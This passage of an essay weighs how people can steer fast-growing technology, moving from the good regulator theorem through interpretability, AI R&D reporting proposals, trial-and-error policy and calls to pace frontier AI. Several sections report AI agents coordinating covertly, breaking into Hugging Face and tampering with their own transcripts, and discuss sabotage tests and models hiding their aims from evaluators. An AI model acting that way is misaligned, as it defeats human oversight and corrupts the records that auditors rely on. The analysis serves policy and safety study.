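In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says the original paper on the theorem may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has read. One complaint is that the word "model" has lost most of its meaning. A caretaker's rule of heating on cold days and not on mild ones satisfies the theorem, although he may know nothing about boilers or insulation. A regulator that merely copied the system's state to its output would also count as a model.

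Another complaint is that the proof assumes perfect knowledge. Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that has to learn about disturbances, but in the proof the regulator picks its response already knowing the state of the system. People who want to steer a technology often struggle to get the knowledge of its state that the theorem assumes they have.

The word "every" is also too strong. Conant and Ashby concede in the body of their paper that other regulators may do just as well without being models, though they dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

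The proof does not cover an ordinary room thermostat. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, but not the weather that disturbs it. When the room gets too cold, it switches the heat on, whatever the cause. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation and judged it primitive because the outcome has to go slightly wrong before the regulator acts, so some variation always remains. They preferred regulation that responds to causes. A cow has both kinds. A centre in its brain generates heat when its blood cools, but nerves in its skin usually detect cold air first, so the cow starts warming itself before its blood temperature drops. Acting on causes can therefore give better results, but acting on errors can still work well enough, as most people find with a thermostat.

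### Repairs and replacements

Wentworth recovers part of the original claim by adding an information bottleneck. His regulator receives some data and stores a summary of it. It later receives more information, which determines the problem it faces, and must act using only the summary and the new information. To save storage, the summary must be as small as possible without making any decision worse.

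A nurse writing notes for the night shift is in much the same position. She doesn't know what will go wrong in the night, so the best short note describes the patient's condition. One word would be enough if the only question that could arise were whether to give a second dose of a drug.

Wentworth proves the general case in two steps. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities for the state of the system, the same decisions are best for both, so a minimal summary will not distinguish between them. If they imply different probabilities, the best decision differs for some later problem, so the summary has to distinguish between them. The summary therefore contains all the information in the data about the state of the system and nothing else, which makes it a model in a much fuller sense. The result depends on a wide enough range of later problems and a regulator that always makes the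 best possible decision.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop the demand for perfection and define having a model differently. They start with an agent, its surroundings and a set of acceptable situations, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent regulates successfully if the situation, once in some part of that set, never leaves that part. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the states of the surroundings that can occur alongside it in that part, and treat the list as what the agent believes to be possible. They prove that the situation stays within bounds exactly when these beliefs change consistently with how the surroundings behave.

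So every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop successfully holds a door open, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the world never changes. Interpreting a detective as having a model is informative, because the detective's beliefs change as the evidence rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues add that the interpretation depends partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent and what it is trying to do. They explicitly reject the conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model.

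Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, takes a third approach and scores a regulator by how much simpler it makes the record of what happens, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce that record. Ruffini shows that if switching the regulator on shortens this program by 100 bits, the regulator and the world probably share about 100 bits of information, and the odds against a shortfall roughly double with each missing bit. He contrasts this with the internal model principle, which engineers have proved for a narrower class of systems. That principle implies, for example, that a controller that reliably cancels a steady hum must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency.

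| Result | What has to hold | What "model" means |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The regulator is optimal, has no needless complexity and knows the state of the system | One fixed response for each state |
| Wentworth, with the bottleneck | Decisions are optimal, storage is costly and later problems vary widely | A summary of what the data reveal about the state |
| Virgo and colleagues | The agent keeps the situation within chosen bounds | Beliefs that an observer can attribute to the agent, perhaps trivial ones |
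| Ruffini | The regulator makes events simpler to describe | Information that the regulator probably shares with the world |
| Internal model principle | The system is linear, and the controller cancels a known class of disturbances completely and robustly | A working copy of whatever generates the disturbance |

### What the mathematics supports

These results concern what a regulator contains or does. They do not show that any person has to understand anything, so they do not contradict the examples of the breeders and the caretaker. A cow regulates its blood temperature without knowing any physiology, and Conant and Ashby allowed that a model might develop as people improved the regulator by trial.

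Understanding is necessary in the sense that a regulator needs some knowledge of the present state. If it has to respond differently to different disturbances, it must receive information about them, or at least about the errors they cause. Ashby's example of the general with too few signallers showed this, and control theorists later proved a data-rate theorem about how fast the information has to arrive. The support for needing to know how a process works is weaker and comes mainly from the bottleneck. A general picture is most valuable to people who must prepare for many possible problems without knowing which will come. Governing a new technology fits that description fairly well, although a government that only wants to avoid the worst outcomes could manage with a rougher picture than the theorem requires.

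The theorems do not support the view that understanding is sufficient for steering. They all assume a regulator whose responses take effect, and whether people can respond effectively is part of the dispute.

Conant and Ashby also assumed that the system's statistics stay constant or change slowly. If the statistics change, the regulator's model must change with them. A self-expanding process alters its own statistics as it grows, so people would have to keep revising any model of it. Applied to such a process, the theorem therefore includes Wiener's condition that understanding keep pace with the process.

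### Looking inside the machines

The most ambitious current attempt to meet Wiener's demand is interpretability, research into how AI models work inside. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", meaning that the forces driving the technology are too powerful to stop, but people can change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and how they introduce them.

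Developers of generative AI train models made of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line. Amodei traces many worries about AI to the resulting opacity. Developers cannot learn much by asking a model whether it would deceive people, just as nobody would rely on asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists.

Early researchers hoped to find a meaning for each neuron, the small computing unit these models are built from. This sometimes worked in image models, where they found a car detector that relied on wheel detectors in an earlier layer. In language models, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts, known as features. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model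 kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They have also traced how features activate one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin.

Amodei hopes that developers will one day give every new model something like a brain scan to look for deception, power-seeking and other faults, then scan it again after trying to fix them. That was still a long way off when he wrote. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the known features may be 3% of the total or less. In one exercise, a team hid a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many teams would have failed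 without the tools.

Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He would bet strongly on having the equivalent of a reliable brain scan for AI models within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also recommended that more researchers join the field, that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, and that export controls keep advanced chips from China. He thought the controls might give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before going further. His plan for steering AI therefore included some slowing down, which he thought would be essentially impossible if the United States and China were equally advanced.

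### Reporting on the growth process

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) want governments to find out how soon the next AI model will arrive and how much of the work on it people still do. Even a perfect examination of a model's internal workings, which would reveal whether it is deceptive, would not answer these questions. The paper's 22 authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They define AI R&D automation as AI systems taking over the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which this automation compresses years of progress into months or less.

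Companies use their newest systems internally before they sell them, so a good deal of automation could happen before outsiders noticed. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws and codes either do not properly cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must report. Some companies voluntarily publish figures, but these vary in what they cover. The September paper therefore proposes that governments consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to officials and independent auditors.

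| What companies would report | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| How far computing power, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow steps such as long training runs hold up progress | Whether an intelligence explosion is likely, or whether something would choke it off |
| How they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers | A better estimate of r, the number that determines whether progress would accelerate or fade after full automation |
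| What fraction of research contributions AI systems produce | How much of the loop already runs without people |
| How fast the efficiency of their algorithms improves | Whether an acceleration has begun |
| How they decide to use AI research systems more widely inside the company | Who approves each expansion, and on what grounds |
| Where AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, and how people oversee them | Whether people still make the choices that matter most |
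| Incidents involving internal AI systems | Whether systems act outside their assigned tasks |

An episode from July 2026 shows why incident reports matter. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on security tests. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The tampering is a problem for any reporting scheme, because an auditor would want to rely on transcripts. For this kind of reason, the September paper goes beyond written reports and suggests that governments could require independent inspectors to work inside AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator's inspectors do at power plants.

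*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 specific measurements in March and set out their weaknesses. Test scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far off it is, because real research is messier than a test. A company can instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments and count how often its monitoring catches the attempts, but this does not reveal whether a system would attempt sabotage unprompted. Companies also have a reason to publish only flattering results, which helps explain why later proposals would make reporting compulsory.

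In the March paper, Chan and colleagues recommend reading several figures together. A rise in the number of high-stakes decisions involving AI systems may be harmless, but it is much more worrying if defects in the systems' work are also rising. The combination matters because they want to track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Counting a company's experts is not enough to measure this, because a company may have the experts and tools to oversee its systems and still not do so, out of negligence or to save money.

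### Whether understanding also speeds the process

Knowing how AI systems work helps people improve and sell them, as Amodei openly acknowledges. He notes that opacity keeps AI out of some markets, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that competitors who dislike this should invest in interpretability too. This may well produce more research into how models work, but it would also bring new customers and money to the process that researchers are trying to catch up with.

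Measuring the growth process carries a similar risk, since a company that learns which bottleneck slows it down most also learns where to spend its money. Chan and colleagues add in the March paper that automating routine work could give researchers more time for oversight, but that they might instead use it to make AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight. Chan and colleagues also suspect that safety research may speed up less than other AI research because its results are harder to measure.

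Staying ignorant would slow the process only if companies held back what they did not understand. They mostly have not, and Amodei himself describes an industry that keeps building more powerful models while knowing little about how they work. The mortgage example shows that ignorance can slow the process in places, but the effect is weak. The objection is also stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Discovering why a model reasons well could help companies build a better one, but a list of incidents, or of the actions AI systems may take without human approval, would help much less.

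Wiener accepted the scientist's creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he denied that this justifies using the powers it gives people as fast as possible. In principle, a company could wait before using what it had learned, but close rivals will make waiting hard.

### Whether knowing brings the power to act

People who get good feedback about a technology, and so no longer have what Wiener calls ataxia, may still be unable to steer it. For example, under the competition that Allan Dafoe describes, a government would have the same reasons to adopt a technology even if it had better reports about the harms.

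In their September paper, Chan and colleagues treat steering as a priority separate from visibility. They list measures for governments to consider, such as safety conditions that companies must meet before they continue, tools for verifying agreements, and ways to pause particular research in data centres. They expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare these measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in, with the indicators serving as triggers.

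*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that it is hard to say what value of a metric indicates too much risk, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published figures would lead to limits. If a company reported that AI systems produced 60% of its research contributions, up from 40% a year earlier, regulators would have no agreed way to tell whether that called for an extra audit, a pause or no action.

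Knowledge can still help to create the power to act. Amodei argues that opacity makes it hard to find solid evidence of danger, and so hard to win support for addressing it. Measurements of the ozone layer helped persuade governments to ban chlorofluorocarbons, even though the scientists who made them had no authority over the chemical industry. But those governments had years to be persuaded. If a quantity doubles every four months and companies report it quarterly, it grows by about two-thirds between reports. Officials who wait for a worrying report before they debate a threshold will therefore be debating an old number.

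## The view that errors can be corrected without foresight

Acting on outdated figures is a serious problem for officials only if they have to be right the first time, and a long tradition in philosophy and political science holds that they don't. On this view, people have always introduced inventions without knowing what would follow, and have managed by noticing what went wrong and changing it, which doesn't require a theory of the whole process.

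### Popper on predicting knowledge

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave this tradition its argument against foresight. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his name for the belief that scholars can find laws of history and use them to forecast where a society is heading. He summarized his argument in five steps.

1. What people know has a strong influence on what happens in history.
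2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there cannot be a science of history that forecasts the way astronomy does.
5. Historicists are therefore attempting something impossible.

Popper thought that even people who see ideas as by-products of material conditions must accept the first premise, and Ellul or Haff could easily accept it. Mises Wire identifies the second premise as the key step. Popper defended it by arguing that anyone who could state today what scientists will discover in 2060 would already have made the discovery. He also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results in advance, because it would have to do the work that produces them. The same is true of a society of predictors who share their findings.

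The argument applies only to predicting the content of discoveries, so other forecasts remain possible. For decades, chip engineers predicted how many transistors they would fit on a chip without knowing what methods they would use. Step 3 also holds only for the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Demographers can estimate how many 60-year-olds will be alive in 2060 because those people have already been born. Popper also allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that a price ceiling will cause a shortage.

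Popper's alternative to rebuilding a whole society was "piecemeal social engineering". A piecemeal reformer picks an urgent evil, makes a limited change, compares the result with what he expected and adjusts. Popper's examples included a new tax, a new kind of insurance and a reform of the prisons. He distrusted wholesale plans because a government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result, so it cannot learn from its mistakes. It also has a motive to silence the people who report them. Ashby's warning about complex systems implies that even a small reform has side-effects, but Popper would answer that small reforms at least keep the confusion manageable.

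### Policy by small comparisons

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials mostly worked the way Popper said reformers should, and that textbooks were wrong to make them ashamed of it. Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could in principle list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, rank them, and rate every possible policy against the list. Lindblom called this the root method, because it starts again from fundamentals each time. He thought it impossible for any complex problem, and contrasted it with a branch method that starts from the present situation.

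| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Rank them first, then look for means | Choose aims and policies together, by asking how much of one good to give up for another |
| Options | Consider every policy | Consider a few that differ slightly from the current one |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to an agreed end | People with different ends can agree on it |
| Theory | Essential for predicting effects | Less important, because earlier small changes hint at what the next will do |

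An administrator who uses the branch method might compare a slightly tighter budget with a slightly looser one, expect to be only partly right, and return to the matter the next year. He will overlook important effects, but Lindblom relied on other agencies and interest groups to complain about whatever one office neglected, so together they could notice more than any single official.

He admitted that officials could miss an excellent policy because no chain of small steps led to it. In 1964 Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, made a more damaging objection, that small changes are enough only where existing policies are tolerable and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. A self-expanding process keeps changing the problems and the means, so past experience may be a poor guide to current choices.

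### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

David Collingridge described this difficulty for technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes his warning that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then the technology is entrenched through the kind of momentum that Hughes described.

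Collingridge tried to keep technologies easy to change, because he expected little from the better forecasts that some readers call for. He wanted decision-makers to prefer options that they could reverse quickly and cheaply, and whose errors would be quick and cheap to find and would do little damage in the meantime. On this reasoning, a power company unsure of future demand would build several small stations in two years each rather than a giant one in ten. It would also use more than one design and supplier, and pay someone to look for signs that it had been wrong.

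This flexibility is expensive, as Collingridge recognised. The giant station may produce cheaper electricity, and a company that keeps a second design alive pays for something it may never use. His remedy also needs a little foresight, since people have to judge in advance which choices will be hard to undo. This is usually easier than predicting social effects. For example, people can see before starting a ten-year building project that it will be difficult to abandon in its ninth year.

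Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. Unfortunately, the dilemma alone suggests helplessness, while the rest of his work is about what to do. The dilemma also applies more strongly in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* considers knowledge and control separately, and finds that people have had most trouble with newly identified causes of harm, with risks that depend on how society reacts, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities, a description that fits AI rather well.

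### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol shows both halves of the dilemma over a century. In 1921, chemists at General Motors discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped "knock", the premature burning of fuel that limited engine power (Chemistry World, 2021). The fuel went on sale in 1923.

People knew that lead was a poison. The US Assistant Surgeon General issued a health warning almost at once, according to The Drive's *Leaded gasoline finally banned worldwide after last country uses up its supply*. A spokesperson for the additive's maker, however, called it an "apparent gift of God". In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to the additive at a New Jersey refinery. The makers suspended sales the next year, then resumed them after a government committee reported in January 1926 that it found no good grounds for a ban but urged further study. Nobody had established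 whether small doses, breathed by everyone for decades, would do harm. A few months of research could not settle that question, and the companies treated this uncertainty as evidence of safety.

The harm turned out to be severe. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* lists raised blood pressure, kidney damage and impaired brain development in children. But by the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained the additive, and carmakers and refiners had designed engines and plants around it. American regulators began phasing out lead that decade. Limits on other pollutants helped, because new cars needed catalytic converters to meet them, and lead ruins the converters. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. UNEP (2021), the UN's environment programme, counted 117 countries still using it in 2002. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using it in 2006,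 and Algeria, the last country to stop, did so in July 2021.

Defenders of trial and correction can point out that governments removed one additive and kept the cars, without needing a theory of motorised society. Critics can answer that the correction came nearly a hundred years after the first sale and did nothing for the children already harmed. The critics' account of what happened is the stronger one, but the case is evidence of what happens when people ignore Collingridge's advice. Chemists already knew in the 1920s that alcohol also reduced knock, so companies could have kept it available as an alternative. Governments could have measured lead in people's blood from the start, but for decades they left most of that research to industry-paid scientists.

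### Von Neumann's answer

John von Neumann's conversation with Ulam about runaway progress opened this subject. In a Fortune magazine article, *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that earlier generations had absorbed new technology partly by spreading over more territory, and that the Earth had become too small for this. His examples included nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate. He did not think governments could ban the dangerous techniques and keep the useful ones, because the same science produced both.

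Von Neumann concluded that no general cure existed. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces his line that any search for "automatically safe channels" would end in frustration. He held that the only safety available was relative and came from day-to-day judgement. In the closing passage, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints, he said that most first guesses about such transformations are wrong and that it would be unreasonable to demand a complete recipe in advance. People could specify only the qualities they would need: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

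Von Neumann was hopeful because humanity had faced similar tests before and had come through "after varying amounts of trouble". This is weak evidence, because only a species that survived its earlier tests can look back on them. The record would contain no fatal failures however dangerous the tests had been. He also asked whether people could adjust fast enough, and did not claim to know.

### AI as a normal technology

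The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have enough time to correct errors with AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies through ordinary institutions that could respond. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, deciding as a person or firm to adopt a product, and the product's spread through society. They argue that benefits and harms come mainly from use, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause a sudden change outside it.

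Each stage has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, factory owners gained little from electricity, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, surpassed every human player within hours because losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took over two decades because a crash can kill someone. Hospitals found that one company's tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. In testing, the tool had used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was information it could not have in real use. Failures like this make organisations slower to trust the next system.

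Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use the time to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. Email filters and browser protections stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, regulators strengthened the circuit breakers that halt trading, and they did not need to have foreseen the crash to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful AI to a few organisations, because many products would then share the same flaws and a single leak could defeat the whole policy.

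Their opponents accept much of the history but doubt it will repeat. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the argument that very capable systems might remove the obstacles to their own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each workplace. Electric motors, by contrast, could not redesign the factories that used them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters who expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years say the resulting systems would make the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better machine design cannot remove many of these limits, such as laws and the pace of experiments on people, because they lie outside the machines.

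They have revised or qualified the case several times since.

- **How adoption feels.** In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they said they had been wrong to dismiss the sense of a sudden wave as a mere bias. High prices and slow connections once gave people years to get used to the internet. AI companies release new abilities to everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them. The two authors still think that habits and organisations change slowly.
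- **Self-improvement.** The same guide concedes that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. In November 2025 they went further in a joint statement with their opponents, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. If developers build and deploy a strong form of general AI within a decade, it says, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.
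- **Misuse.** In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they stressed that slow diffusion gives no protection against attackers, who do not have to reorganise a company before doing damage. They did not expect a smooth transition by default.
- **Control.** The 2025 guide said that controlling AI did not seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthroughs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that known methods would have prevented it, but that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace only with adequate investment. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how companies govern themselves as a way to pace the frontier.

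The concession about self-improvement matters most, and there is now some evidence on it. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), the testing organisation METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics pointed to heavy redactions in the public report and to Anthropic's growing spending on computing. Even if the figure is right, it measures model development and gives little indication of how fast hospitals or banks change. Still, the finding makes it harder to treat self-improvement as a remote exception.

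### What correction depends on

People can do without foresight only if they can see their errors, survive them, and correct them before the technology becomes entrenched.

Some technologies' harms are easier to see than others'. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a driverless car hits someone, investigators can usually trace the cause and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to their users. The harm from lead was also hard to trace, because no doctor could examine one child and tell which lost ability was due to petrol. AI agents may also hide their mistakes, as the ones that tampered with their transcripts did. Trial and correction therefore works best on harms that are quick, local and easy to trace. Finding other harms takes funded research, often before anyone can identify a victim.

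Slow diffusion helps less with entrenchment than it may appear to. Leaded petrol took about five decades to reach nearly every pump. That was ample time to reconsider, but companies spent it building more refineries and engines that depended on lead. Delay is useful only if institutions act during it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that American governments have underinvested in resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They could point to no concrete federal action by May 2026, even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and audits. Software can also be hard to withdraw, because a firm that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work cannot return to its old methods by switching a program off.

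Critics attack the survival condition hardest, because people can't learn from an error that nobody survives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises this objection in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some possible invention would devastate civilisation by default. If every major new technology carried a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would be about 37%. But if the lessons of each technology halved the risk from the next, the combined risk would stay below 2% however many followed. Defenders therefore need to show that people can learn enough from small failures to avoid a ruinous one.

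Defenders of this view answer partly with Popper's rule about small steps. A reformer who follows the rule never tries an experiment too large to recover from, so a reckless gamble violates the method rather than exposing a flaw in it. This reply works well for a government that chooses its own reforms, but less well for a process that nobody directs, where competing firms decide how large the next step will be.

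Narayanan and Kapoor argue that warning signs usually precede disasters. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. This example depends on the robot behaving the same way when little is at stake as it would with real power. A system that concealed its aims would pass its tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining the system's internals and using other AI systems to detect it.

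Narayanan and Kapoor also expect defences spread across society to limit the damage from any one failure. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can screen orders without knowing where the design came from. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* supports this approach, arguing that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and need less sweeping remedies. But Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a company whose agent controlled nearly every consumer device might "take down civilization with it". They would prevent this by keeping power dispersed, partly through openly released models, although they accept that such releases could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

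Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that no available policy removes the possibility of an unsurvivable error. A government that relies on restricting AI to a few companies will neglect its other defences, and will be exposed if someone finds a much cheaper way to train AI. They add that estimates of the probability of catastrophe have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events and no precise model. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who claims to know that the risk is low. They advise policymakers to be ready to change course if AI stops behaving like a normal technology. This advice depends on officials recognising the change while they can still act on it.

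## The view that the process must be slowed

People who doubt that officials will recognise such a change in time argue that if institutions cannot learn to move as fast as the process, someone has to slow the process to a speed that institutions can match. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares governments facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

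### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom made the most general case for restraint in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes mainly to luck. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

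Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make, but nobody could have known it would be so hard to build before physicists worked out the details. He imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

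Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, no authority can solve the hardest problems of global coordination, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

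| Kind | How the devastation comes about | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (type 1) | A few destructive people gain a cheap and powerful weapon | The bomb made from metal and glass |
| Safe first strike (type 2a) | Powerful states have an incentive to use a destructive capability | Two rivals who could each wipe out the other's arsenal by attacking first |
| Worse global warming (type 2b) | Very many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one |
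| Surprising strangelets (type 0) | Inventors set off a danger they did not know about | A physics experiment that starts a runaway reaction |

Experts have made errors of the last kind. In 1954 American physicists expected a bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would stay inert, reacted.

It is hard to establish whether the urn contains a black ball, because history so far would look the same if it held none or only a few. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks a similar question about "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions with which a small group could do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably find some under present institutions, but admits he is relying partly on intuition. He suspects that training in physics or chemistry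 gives people a stronger sense of what may lie hidden in nature than training in economics does. He also points out that the most direct proof would be to publish a detailed path to extinction, which sensible people are reluctant to do.

Bostrom rejects ending all invention because it would be nearly impossible to enforce and, he thinks, a catastrophe in itself. He considers instead how a society could survive inventing a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Stopping individuals from using it for mass destruction might take policing so thorough that almost nobody could evade it. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for signs of forbidden activity, and officers check what it flags. This policing would not restrain states, so he adds global governance strong enough to prevent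 any state from defying it.

Bostrom warns that such a system could serve a tyrant, and that a global tyranny would have no outside rivals to bring it down. Even a system that officials built and left switched off would be risky, because a later government might switch it on. He therefore treats the hypothesis as one consideration among several, and its truth alone would not justify building any of this.

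Slowing technological development helps only if protection improves over time, so that society is better prepared for each invention. The same dangerous inventions would still arrive, and if each carried a fixed risk, spreading them over more years would not improve the chance of surviving them all. In some fields, protection probably does improve with time. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them, one person at a time.

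### What people now propose

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, "frontier" being the industry's word for the most advanced AI. The letter says that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical tools and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi points out that the letter requests the means to slow down later and does not ask anyone to change speed now.

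The letter launched with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The total soon reached 1,324, and Willison highlights Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI; and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The signatures show that concern reaches the top of the companies building AI. But they commit nobody to anything, and Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague.

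Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Since about the summer, he said, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally wayward group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

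1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

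Amodei wants companies to pace AI development rather than halt it, taking enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm this. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He saw little sense in calls for a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but he considers current models a "gold mine" of such lessons.

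This answers the question of what people would do with the time, but if stronger models always teach researchers more, there will always be a reason to build one more before slowing down. The argument works only if there is a point at which another generation of models adds more danger than knowledge. Amodei's judgement that the industry has reached that point is based largely on the events of one summer.

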